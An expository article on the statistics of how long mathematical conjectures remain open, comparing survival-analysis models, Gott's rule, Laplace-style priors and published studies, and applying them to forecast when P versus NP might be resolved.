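# How long open mathematical conjectures take to be resolved, and what that implies for dating conceptual problems

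## Posing, resolving and measuring the wait

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that someone proposed as true, or asked about, and that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Some conjectures stay open for a few months and others for centuries. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians had no proof of it until 2026. Since about 2010 a handful of researchers have collected these waiting times to see whether they follow a pattern that would let anyone forecast the next resolution.

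Patterns in how long conjectures take to be resolved are also useful to people outside mathematics who estimate when conceptual problems will be solved. These problems need a new idea or definition, and even their statement may be unsettled. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, has many such problems, but the field is too young to have a long record of solving them. Mathematics has a long record, though its dates are less certain than they appear.

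### How a conjecture ends

A proof derives the statement from accepted axioms by steps of logic, and it has to cover every case. Checking examples, however many, cannot prove a statement about infinitely many numbers. A refutation can be much shorter, since one counterexample is enough. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. No counterexample was known until the 1960s, when a computer search found 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which uses four fifth powers where the conjecture requires at least five.

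A conjecture can also end by being shown undecidable from the accepted axioms. Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis of 1878 says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that it cannot be refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from them either, provided the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians may still look for new axioms that would decide it, but as a question about the standard axioms, it closed in 1963, after 85 years.

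### When the wait begins

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in a 1971 paper. But Gödel had already written to John von Neumann in March 1956 about what *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (Computational Complexity, 2006) calls "something close to" the same problem. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (2014) accepts that the letter can be seen as the first formulation. The problem is still open at the end of 2026, 55 years after Cook's paper and 70 years after Gödel's letter.

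The choice of start date changes the forecast. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan (2019) tried a rule whose only input is a problem's age. If you come across a problem at a random moment in its life, the rule gives a 50% chance that it will stay open for between one third and three times its present age from then on. Counting from 1956, they got a range of 2040 to 2208. Counting from 1971, the same rule gives 2035 to 2163. The later start seems better for measuring difficulty, because the 1956 letter came to light only in the late 1980s and nobody could have been working from it before then.

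Older problems are harder to date. The honeycomb conjecture is that regular hexagons divide the plane into equal areas with the least total wall length. Its usual starting date is about 36 BC, when the Roman author Varro mentioned the idea in a book on agriculture. Hales, in *The Honeycomb Conjecture*, calls the origin "somewhat obscure" because the Greek mathematician Zenodorus may have discussed it around 180 BC, but only fragments of his book survive. Varro also believed that geometers had already proved it. In 1943 László Fejes Tóth proved it for cells without inward dents, which left the general case as a sharply defined open problem. Hales proved the general case in 1999. The wait is 2,034 years if counted from Varro and 56 if counted from Fejes Tóth.

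### When it ends

A resolution date can also be wrong because mathematicians accepted a false proof. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that this holds for every map. Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake eleven years later, and that another false proof, by Peter Tait, went unrefuted from 1880 to 1891. The problem stayed open until 1976, but a list of waiting times compiled in 1885 would have recorded it as solved after 27 years.

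Even the 1976 date for the proof of the four colour theorem was not secure at first. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced their proof that year, but it relied on about 1,200 hours of computer time and 400 pages of microfiche, and by their own account few mathematicians read it in detail. Thomas and three colleagues tried to verify it, soon gave up, and devised their own proof, which also needed a computer. A fully computer-checked version followed in 2005. Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that its main purpose was to explore what proof-checking software could do, but it also removed the need to trust programs that nobody could check by reading them.

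Andrew Wiles nearly repeated Kempe's experience. He presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. According to a history of the problem by the AI company Anthropic, the repair took about a year and the help of Richard Taylor, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995.

In 1611 Kepler posed his conjecture on the densest packing of equal balls. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) dates the proof to 1998 and its full publication to 2006. The referees were strongly convinced, but they could not finish checking the proof and never certified it completely. The later computer check covers a reworked proof rather than the 1998 text, in which the team found one significant error. A sensible convention is to date a resolution from the first public argument that experts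 go on to accept with at most modest repairs. This can be applied only in hindsight, so the newest entries in any list are provisional.

Computer checking shortens that provisional period. The published account of the formal check of Kepler's conjecture came some seventeen years after the proof. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that Lean, software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, had checked the proof settling the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, by the time he woke up. Quanta Magazine also reported a Lean check of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A formal check does not change the date of resolution for a proof that experts had long accepted. Anthropic's AI agents confirmed Wiles's date for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, when they wrote its first complete Lean proof in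 11 days and 13 million lines.

Checking a proof in Lean still takes some judgement. Someone has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the conjecture, and Anthropic ran a program that compared its version with the one in Lean's main community library. Someone also has to check what the proof assumes. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got a nonsense proof past Lean by exploiting a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty piece and its compiled code gave the whole text, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. A careful reader would have caught it, because the list of axioms that Lean prints on request showed an extra one.

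A proof checker cannot establish that a proof is the first. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of mathematics papers that used AI, warns that a paper it classes as resolving an open problem may overlap with earlier work, in which case the true resolution date is earlier. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had to drop 16 of about 160 conjectures because they could not determine both when each was posed and when it was resolved.

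The table gives customary dates for eight well-known cases. The dates for the Adams, Weil and Heawood conjectures come from Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*.

| Conjecture | What it says or concerns | Posed | Resolved | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Which vector bundles become trivial as bundles of spheres (topology) | 1963 | 1971 | 8 |
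| Weil | How the number of solutions of equations over finite number systems behaves | 1949 | 1973 | 24 |
| Heawood | How many colours maps need on surfaces with holes, such as a doughnut | 1890 | 1968 | 78 |
| Poincaré | A finite, edgeless three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point is a sphere | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
| Four colours | Four colours suffice for any flat map | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
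| Fermat | aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for n above 2 | 1637 | 1995 | 358 |
| Kepler | No packing of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space | 1611 | 1998 | 387 |
| Honeycomb | Hexagons divide the plane into equal areas with the least wall | 36 BC | 1999 | 2,034 |

Weil made several conjectures at once, so the wait also depends on whether a list counts them together or separately. Mathematicians proved one part in 1960 and another in 1965 before Pierre Deligne proved the last, which gives separate waits of 11, 16 and 24 years.

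### Counting the problems still open

An average of that last column would mean little, because all eight conjectures are both famous and resolved. Conjectures settled within a year rarely become famous, and leaving out open problems causes an error that statisticians know how to correct.

The tools come from survival analysis, the study of times until an event. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a conjecture's waiting time exceeds t years or, in a dataset, the share of conjectures still open t years after someone posed them. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a problem still open is resolved. If 100 problems are open in January and mathematicians settle two of them by December, the hazard rate that year is about 2%. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the hazard rate as −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which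 the curve falls divided by its height. If the rate is a constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt), and the half-life, the time until half the problems have been resolved, is 0.693/λ.

An open problem is a censored observation because its waiting time exceeds its present age by an unknown amount. When a computer scientist stops a program before it has finished, its running time is censored in the same way. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic formulas, handles unfinished runs with the method described below.

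In an invented set of ten problems posed in different years, mathematicians have resolved five, after 4, 6, 10, 20 and 35 years. The other five have been open for 8, 25, 40, 42 and 60 years. The solved problems took 75/5 = 15 years on average, but four of the five open ones have already been open longer than that. Solved problems are a biased sample, because a problem that takes 80 years cannot be among them until 80 years have passed. Counting each open problem's current age as its full wait raises the average to 250/10 = 25 years, which is still too low because all five waits will grow.

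The Kaplan–Meier method includes each open problem for as long as it has been under observation. For each age tᵢ at which problems were resolved, nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before that age, and dᵢ is the number resolved at that age. The fraction that remained open is 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ, and S(t) is the product of these fractions for all tᵢ up to t.

| Age at resolution | Open just before | Fraction that came through | Kaplan–Meier curve | Constant rate of 2% |
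|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The count falls from nine to seven between ages 6 and 10 because one problem was resolved at age 6 and another, still open, is only eight years old. That open problem counts as a survivor at ages 4 and 6, then leaves the calculation. The curve drops below one half at 35 years, whereas the median wait for the solved problems alone is 10 years. The curve ends at 60 years because none of the ten problems has been observed for longer.

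The method assumes that problems leave observation for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If the newest problems on a list are also the easiest, the curve is wrong.

The last column of the table makes a stronger assumption, that the hazard rate never changes, which allows one number to summarize the whole dataset. Under a constant rate λ, a problem solved after t years contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and a problem open at age c contributes e^(−λc). With d resolutions and a total of Y years at risk across solved and open problems, the likelihood is λᵈe^(−λY), which is largest at λ = d/Y. Here that is 5/250, or 2% a year, which gives a half-life of about 35 years and a mean wait of 50. Using only the solved problems would give 5/75, or nearly 7% a year, and a half-life of about 10 years.

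Five resolutions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65% to 4.7% a year, which puts the half-life between 15 and 107 years. Disputed dates add to the uncertainty, some more than others. Dating one of the open problems 15 years earlier, as with Gödel's letter, raises the half-life from 35 years to 37. If instead the proof that closed a problem after 35 years turns out to be false, like Kempe's, and the problem is now 45 years old and still open, there are four resolutions in 260 years at risk, and the half-life is 45 years.

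## Simple models of how long a problem stays open

The 2% rate in that example assumes that all ten problems share one constant hazard rate. Other assumptions give very different forecasts from the same history. P versus NP, for example, had been open for 55 years in 2026, counting from Cook's paper. Under the models below, its chance of being resolved by 2036 ranges from about 1% to 28%, before allowing for any change in how mathematicians work.

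### A constant rate

Under a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that a problem stays open for at least t years is S(t) = e^(−λt). If the problem has already been open for a years, the chance that it stays open for another t is S(a+t)/S(a), which also equals e^(−λt). Statisticians call this model memoryless because the result doesn't depend on a. Radioactive decay is memoryless too, since an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

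At 1% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette settled on for famous conjectures, the chance that an open conjecture is resolved within the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, whether it was posed last year or in 1700. The half-life is 69 years and the mean wait is 100 years.

Taken literally, the model implies that decades of failed attempts are no evidence of how hard a problem is, and that partial results bring a solution no closer. Neither is believable. Failed attempts should lower the estimated chance of a solution soon, while partial results should raise it. The model is still a useful baseline because it has only one parameter.

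### Easy and hard problems together

Suppose half the problems in a group are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.001. Each problem's rate stays constant, but the group's rate, which is the average over the problems still open, falls over time because the easy ones tend to be solved first.

| Age (years) | Share of problems still open | Easy problems among those open | Group's hazard rate per year |
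|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 68% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 56% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 45% | under 0.01% | 0.10% |

The group's rate falls to a thirtieth of its starting value in 50 years, although no problem has become any harder.

The same mathematics applies to a single problem whose solution rate is unknown. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works through the case in which every rate between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely at the start. Averaging the exponential curves gives the probability that the problem is still open after time t, S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). After a long time, the effective hazard rate is close to 1/t. Each year without a solution is evidence against the higher rates, so the forecast of the remaining time lengthens even though the problem has not changed.

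A falling hazard rate in a set of conjectures may therefore mean that individual problems become less likely to be solved as they age, perhaps because people give up on them, or only that the easy ones have already been solved. Ord notes that one could tell these cases apart by measuring each object's own rate or by running repeated trials on one object, but repeated trials are impossible for a conjecture.

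The rate also can't fall below a certain level if every problem has some minimum chance of being solved each year. In the table, it levels off at 0.1% a year, and from then on the group behaves like the constant-hazard model. The rate keeps falling towards zero only if some problems can have a chance arbitrarily close to zero.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His method also applies to an event that has never happened. Let p be the unknown chance of success on each trial, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After n failures, each value of p is weighted by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n failures in a row at that value, and the average of p is 1/(n+2). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n+m+1).

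If each year counts as a trial, P versus NP has had 55 failures. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/57 (1.8%) chance that it will be resolved in the next year and a 10/66 (15.2%) chance that it will be resolved in the next ten.

But treating each year as one trial is an arbitrary choice. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show why this matters using an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into N equal trials gives (N+1)/(2N+1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The results differ because each choice of trial length implies a different prior belief about how often earthquakes occur.

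Their time-invariant rule takes this limit. After T years without a success, the chance of going another t years without one is (1 + t/T)⁻¹. For P versus NP, this gives a 15.4% chance of a resolution within ten years. The yearly version gives nearly the same result, because the choice of trial makes little difference after 55 years of failure.

For new problems the choice of trial length matters more, and all the answers are too high. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson calculates that at the very start of a research effort, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years with yearly trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with monthly trials. The time-invariant version is also too high, giving a conjecture posed one year ago a 91% chance of resolution in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when the record is short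 and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Nuño Sempere collected 206 conjectures for *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* (2023), so the rule's forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### Starting from a lower chance

Laplace's rule is too optimistic about new problems because it gives the first trial an even chance of success. Davidson, who wanted to forecast when AI would match humans at virtually any cognitive task, replaced it with a more general rule. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

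1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any trials have taken place. The number v sets how firmly to hold that estimate. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, because the rule is equivalent to assuming that v successes had already occurred in vN earlier trials. Adding n real failures makes v successes in vN + n trials, which gives the formula. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1.

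Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of v with a first-trial chance of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success (v = 1), the chance drops to 1/200, and with ten it drops only to 1/110. As v grows without limit, n/v approaches zero and the chance approaches a constant 1/N, as in the constant-hazard model. The choice between a constant rate and a Laplace-style rule is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how sure one initially was of the rate.

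For P versus NP, setting N = 100 makes the first year's chance match the 1% rate. With v = 1, the 55 failures reduce the next year's chance to 1/155 and the ten-year chance to 6.1%. With v = 10, the ten-year chance is 9.0%.

Davidson mostly used one virtual success and found that the result depended far more on N than on the number of virtual successes. N is by definition an estimate made before the problem's history began, so it has to come from other problems thought to be similar. Davidson's choices included mathematical conjectures.

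### Forecasting from age alone

The age-only rule that Lipton and Regan applied to P versus NP needs no starting estimate and is a case of one that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. A random moment in something's life has a 50% chance of falling in the first half, in which case at least as much time remains as has already passed. More generally, the chance that its remaining life is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1+Y). For an open problem aged a, the chance of a resolution within t more years is then t/(a+t), the same as under the time-invariant Laplace rule. For P versus NP, at age 55, the chance of a resolution within 10 years is 10/65, or 15.4%. Gott's 95% range for its remaining life runs from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age, or from 17 months to 2,145 years.

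The rule has passed some tests. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared. Assuming none stayed in office past age 100, about 94.6% of the 312 decided cases fell within the rule's 95% range. Ord adds that 42 of the 44 New York plays running that day had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges.

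These successes are less impressive than they look. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) argues that the rule must hold for a whole population observed at a random time, whatever the lifespans are, but need not hold for one member whose age is known. In 1999, to make this point, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues, picked the six over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined the bets, all six of which Caves would have won.

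Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24, and that the oldest are special by definition. This defence is fair, but it counts against using the rule on famous open conjectures, which people often single out because they are old. The rule also fails for new problems. Gott would not apply it at a wedding, because guests are invited to see the beginning of a marriage. Someone who reads a conjecture in the paper that poses it is likewise seeing the beginning of the problem. Lipton learned of P versus NP within months of Cook's paper, and Gott's rule, applied then, would have given the problem almost no chance of staying open until today.

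Caves allows the rule for a single case only when no typical timescale can be identified. This rules out dogs, for example, because people know roughly how long dogs live. The timescale for conjectures is much less clear, so the rule is more defensible for them, at least for someone with no data on other conjectures.

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. Ord shows that in exact versions of the effect, the probability of lasting to age t is proportional to 1/t^α, which gives a hazard rate of α/t. With α = 1, the median remaining life equals the present age, which is Gott's rule. Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the effect, said that the average remaining life equals the present age. This requires α = 2, so the two versions cannot both be true of the same things. For P versus NP, using α = 2 instead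 of α = 1 nearly doubles the chance of a resolution within ten years, to 28%. A forecast based on the Lindy effect therefore requires an estimate of α.

### Does Gott's rule contradict a constant rate?

In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan argued that Gott's rule and the 1% rate conflict for old conjectures. Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that a problem lasts at least another third of its age. For a conjecture aged 87 that means 29 more years, but at 1% a year the chance of lasting that long is 0.99²⁹, just under 75%. The gap widens for older conjectures. A 2% rate fitted the data better once conjectures solved quickly were left out, and at that rate the conflict starts at 43 years. A century-old conjecture has a 67% chance of lasting another 50 years under Gott's rule, but only 36% under the 2% rate. Lipton and Regan concluded that at least one of the two arguments must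 be invalid.

Their arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that every conjecture has a hazard rate of exactly 1% and that mathematicians pose new ones at a steady pace. The ages of the conjectures open on a given day then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 years. Their remaining waits follow the same distribution, independently of age. The share that will last at least Y times their present age is

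∫ λe^(−λa) · e^(−λYa) da = 1/(1+Y), integrating over all ages a from 0 upwards.

A constant rate of resolution gives Gott's rule across the whole population of conjectures, but not at each age. For Y = 1/3, the rule gives a 75% chance that a conjecture will stay open for at least another third of its current age. Under the constant rate, that chance is 90% for a conjecture aged 30 years, 75% for one aged 87, and 51% for one aged 200. Gott's rule is therefore too low for young conjectures and too high for old ones, and these errors cancel across the population.

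The age of 87 also has no special significance, since it comes from choosing the 75% statement. The even-odds version of Gott's rule matches the 1% rate at 69 years, and the yearly chances are equal at 100 years, where 1/a is 1%. P versus NP is younger than all these ages, so Gott's rule gives it a higher chance of resolution than the constant rate does.

The cancellation depends on new conjectures appearing at a steady pace, but Hisano and Sornette found that the number added each year grew by about 2% a year. In a growing field, a random open problem is more likely to be early in its life than late. With 2% growth and a 1% hazard rate, 90% of open conjectures would last at least another third of their current age, whereas under Gott's rule the figure would be 75%.

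The choice of forecast for an old conjecture depends on whether its rate of resolution, λ, is known. Gott accepts the exponential forecast when λ is known, and derives the 1/(1+Y) rule only for an unknown λ. The 1% figure is an average over conjectures of very different difficulty, so it can't be treated as the known rate for any one of them. For a conjecture that has survived 300 years of serious attempts, 1% is probably too high unless methods have recently changed.

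### Problems of unknown difficulty

Years are a crude measure of effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a problem as having a difficulty D and being solved only when the resources spent on it, which could be money or researchers' working time, reach D. Cotton-Barratt's examples include the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows its D to within a factor of ten.

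Someone who knows that little about D might treat it as equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest y. The chance of success by the time z units of resources have been spent is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If z units have been spent without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is 1/(z·ln(y/z)). This chance falls roughly as 1/z, as under Gott's rule, but with an extra factor that depends on y.

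Cotton-Barratt suggests using this approach for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing D. This means y must be at least about 2,150 times x. If effort on P versus NP is steady and x is one year of it, the smallest y allowed is about 2,150 years, which gives a 4.6% chance of a resolution in the next ten years. Lowering y to 200 years would raise that chance to 13%. The choice of y is a guess, but y is easier to think about than α.

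Mathematicians usually know something about how close they are to a solution, and that knowledge can matter more than the formula. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion power, where we can safely say that spending another $100 today will not be enough to achieve it. Counting the solved parts of a problem can mislead, though, because one remaining part may contain almost all of the difficulty.

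### What makes the rate rise

All the forecasts so far either hold the hazard rate constant or make it fall with age. But the number of mathematicians has grown, and they have better tools and more theorems to build on. If a problem's rate changes over time, the survival curve is e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the yearly rates up to t. A rate of 1% that grows by 2% a year gives a 10.5% chance of resolution over the next ten years, against 9.5% without growth. Over a century, the chances are 96% with growth and 63% without.

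The number of mathematicians can grow without more work going into each problem. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of new conjectures grew at about the same rate as the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If each mathematician poses as many conjectures as before, additional mathematicians also bring additional problems to work on. A famous problem can still attract a growing share of the effort.

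Growth in effort matters more when the forecast is based on past failures. Suppose the effort spent on P versus NP has grown by 2% a year since 1971 and continues to do so. The next ten years would then account for a quarter of all the effort from 1971 to 2036, so applying Gott's rule to effort instead of years raises the ten-year chance of a resolution from 15% to 25%. Davidson found a similar effect for human-level AI. Counting trials by growth in total researcher-years instead of calendar years raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

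The rate at which open problems are solved can fall across a group even if it is rising for each problem in it. Ord shows that even if every object's hazard rate grows as a power of its age, enough uncertainty about the scale of those rates still produces a Lindy effect. A flat or falling solution rate for a set of conjectures is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians have not become more productive.

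A sudden change of method is harder to allow for. *Favorite Theorems of the Next Ten Years* (2021), a later post on Lipton's blog, discusses Kevin Buzzard's suggestion that advances in AI come as a phase change, with a year of rapid progress after a long period of slow and apparently predictable work. Forecasts made during the slow period would then be too cautious. If the rate for P versus NP stayed at 1% a year for five years and then jumped to 10%, the chance of resolution within ten years would be 42%.

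After such a jump, the earlier failures are weak evidence about the new rate. Davidson's method allows for this by restarting the count of failures, but then the starting estimate determines nearly all of the result. With the count restarted one year ago, Laplace's rule gives P versus NP an 83% chance of being resolved over the next ten years, while N = 100 with one virtual success gives 9%. Better methods would also justify a smaller N, but there may be little evidence yet about how much smaller.

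### Proof and refutation as separate endings

Proving a conjecture usually takes different work from finding a counterexample, so it makes sense to estimate separate hazard rates for proofs and refutations, dividing the number of each by the total years the conjectures were open. Hisano and Sornette counted both together as resolutions. Proofs that the axioms cannot decide a question would need a third rate.

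For a large group of conjectures, the rates of proof and refutation can be added together. If 1% of open conjectures are proved each year and 0.5% are refuted, the total rate is 1.5%, and 53% are resolved within 50 years. Two thirds of these, or 35% of the original group, are proved. Using the 1% proof rate alone would give 39%, because it would count proofs of conjectures that had already been refuted.

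A conjecture can be proved only if it is true and refuted only if it is false, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being true, and that a true conjecture would be proved at a rate of 1% a year and a false one refuted at 5%. The overall hazard rate starts at 3% a year. After 50 years without a resolution, the chance that the conjecture is true has risen to 88%, because a counterexample would probably have been found by then, and the hazard rate has fallen to about 1.5%. Uncertainty about whether a conjecture is true therefore makes the hazard rate fall over time, just as a mix of easy and hard problems does.

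The two rates also depend on what people choose to work on. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, from a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists, describes several questions about the limits of computation whose answers were the opposite of what most of the field expected. It advises researchers to try both to prove and to disprove what they believe. If nearly everyone believes a false conjecture and works only on proving it, it may stay open for a long time even though a counterexample would not be hard to find.

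### Ten more years of P versus NP

The table shows each model's estimate of the chance that P versus NP will be resolved within the next ten years. For comparison, it includes a conjecture posed one year ago and one posed 200 years ago. All the estimates assume that effort and methods don't change.

| Model | Aged 1 | P versus NP, aged 55 | Aged 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
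| Half easy (rate 0.1), half hard (rate 0.001) | 31% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 83% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Gott's rule, or time-invariant Laplace | 91% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Lindy effect with α = 2 | 99% | 28% | 9.3% |
| Davidson, N = 100, v = 1 | 9.1% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Davidson, N = 100, v = 10 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Cotton-Barratt, range of 1 to 2,150 years | 31% | 4.6% | 2.1% |

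Dating the problem from Gödel's 1956 letter lowers the forecast under Gott's rule to 12.5% and leaves the constant-rate forecast at 9.5%. This change is small compared with the differences between the models.

Waiting for P versus NP to be resolved would do little to decide between the models. If it is still open in 2036, the odds will shift towards the constant rate over Gott's rule by a factor of only 1.07, and if someone has resolved it by then, they will shift towards Gott's rule by a factor of 1.6. The models disagree most about new conjectures, where their forecasts range from 9% to 99%, so tracking a list of problems from the day each was posed would distinguish between them much faster than watching any single famous problem.

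## Studies of famous conjectures after the fact

Three studies have estimated how fast mathematicians resolve famous conjectures, and one of them is the source of the 1% rate applied to P versus NP. All three started with problems that were already well known and then looked up their dates. The two that included open problems estimated half-lives of 69 and 117 years. Either estimate could change by a factof about two depending on how conjectures come to be listed.

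### Eighteen solved problems

The 25 December 2010 issue of New Scientist included a series of articles that used past progress to predict when future discoveries would be made. In one of them, Arbesman and Courtland forecast when P versus NP would be solved. According to Hisano and Sornette, Arbesman and Courtland looked at how long 18 solved problems had remained open, worked out roughly what share had been solved within any given number of years, and put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at about 50%.

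One reader soon objected on New Scientist's website that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved", which makes waits look shorter than they are. In February 2011 the magazine printed a letter from D. Bolton, who argued that using a single distribution of waiting times means assuming that mathematics always moves at the same pace, when there are now far more mathematicians, and they have computers, the internet and a larger stock of theorems. If Bolton is right, future waits will tend to be shorter than past ones, so his objection would shorten the forecast, while the first would lengthen it.

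A larger set of solved problems gives an idea of how much the first objection matters. Kang and colleagues list 61 conjectures proved since 1960, with a median wait of 33 years and a mean of 55. P versus NP had gone 39 years without a solution when the article appeared, and it would be 53 years old in 2024. Of the 26 conjectures that took longer than 39 years, seven (27%) were proved by year 53, compared with 42 (69%) of the full list. Including conjectures that are still open would lower the 27% further.

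Bolton's objection is harder to test. Kang and colleagues averaged the waits of conjectures proved in the same year and found no significant trend across the 32 averages. One would expect this if the hazard rate had stayed constant while the number of new conjectures grew steadily, but 32 noisy averages could easily hide a moderate change. The median wait in their table rises from 22.5 years for proofs up to 1996 to 41 years for later ones. This probably reflects the choice of conjectures more than any change in mathematics, because the newest conjecture on the list dates from 1993, so the list contains no quick proofs of anything posed after that.

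P versus NP was still open in August 2026, after the forecast date, according to Trefethen's *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the method, since even a correct 50% forecast leaves an equal chance that the problem stays open.

### The Wikipedia list in 2012

Hisano and Sornette wanted a larger sample that included open problems, so they used Wikipedia's list of conjectures. After dropping those they could not date, they had 144, of which 60 had been proved or refuted by January 2012 and 84 were still open. They acknowledged they could not show that the list was representative, but thought using it was better than doing nothing.

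The number of conjectures in the dataset grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. (One of their printed formulas gives only about 14 conjectures posed by 2000, fewer than the number already solved. This is probably a misprint in the starting date, and it does not affect the growth rate.)

This growth distorts the record because fewer conjectures were posed in earlier years. Even if none had been solved, the number of conjectures of a given age would fall by about 2% for each extra year of age, and solutions can only make it fall faster. An exponential curve that falls at a rate of 0.02 per year is therefore an upper limit on both the share of solved conjectures that took longer than a given time and the share of open conjectures older than a given age.

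In the full dataset, the curve for open conjectures lay above this limit. Hisano and Sornette took this as a sign that the list was missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades. They then removed every conjecture with a wait or age under 20 years, which left 42 solved and 80 open. After that, both curves lay on the limit, apart from the four largest values.

They took the match between the two curves as evidence for a constant hazard rate, and there is a good argument for this. If the number of new conjectures grows steadily, the number solved at age τ divided by the number now open at age τ is proportional to the hazard rate at that age. If solved and open conjectures also have the same distribution of ages, the hazard rate must be the same at every age. But the argument holds only if the list is equally complete for solved and open conjectures, and there are reasons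 to doubt that it is.

To estimate the rate, they simulated lists of conjectures. New conjectures appeared at random, at a pace that grew by 2% a year, and they drew a waiting time for each from a probability distribution. They tried four distributions, adjusting each to match both the trimmed data and the ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones. For the exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, the best-fitting rate was 0.01 a year. In the lognormal, the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity that drifts upwards with random fluctuations takes to reach a threshold, and the Burr type III has a long tail of very slow cases.

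Distributions with an exponential tail seemed to fit slightly better, but the differences were not significant, so Hisano and Sornette chose the exponential because it was the simplest. This choice strongly affects forecasts. The last two columns of the table are new calculations from their fitted parameters.

| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Chance that a conjecture aged 55 is resolved within ten years | Of conjectures open after 20 years, share still open after 300 |
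|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rate 0.01 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Lognormal | mean of logs 4.2, standard deviation 1.2 | 9.8% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | λ = 170, μ = 72.25 | 19% | 0.3% |
| Burr type III | c = 0.5, d = 3 | 6% | 34% |

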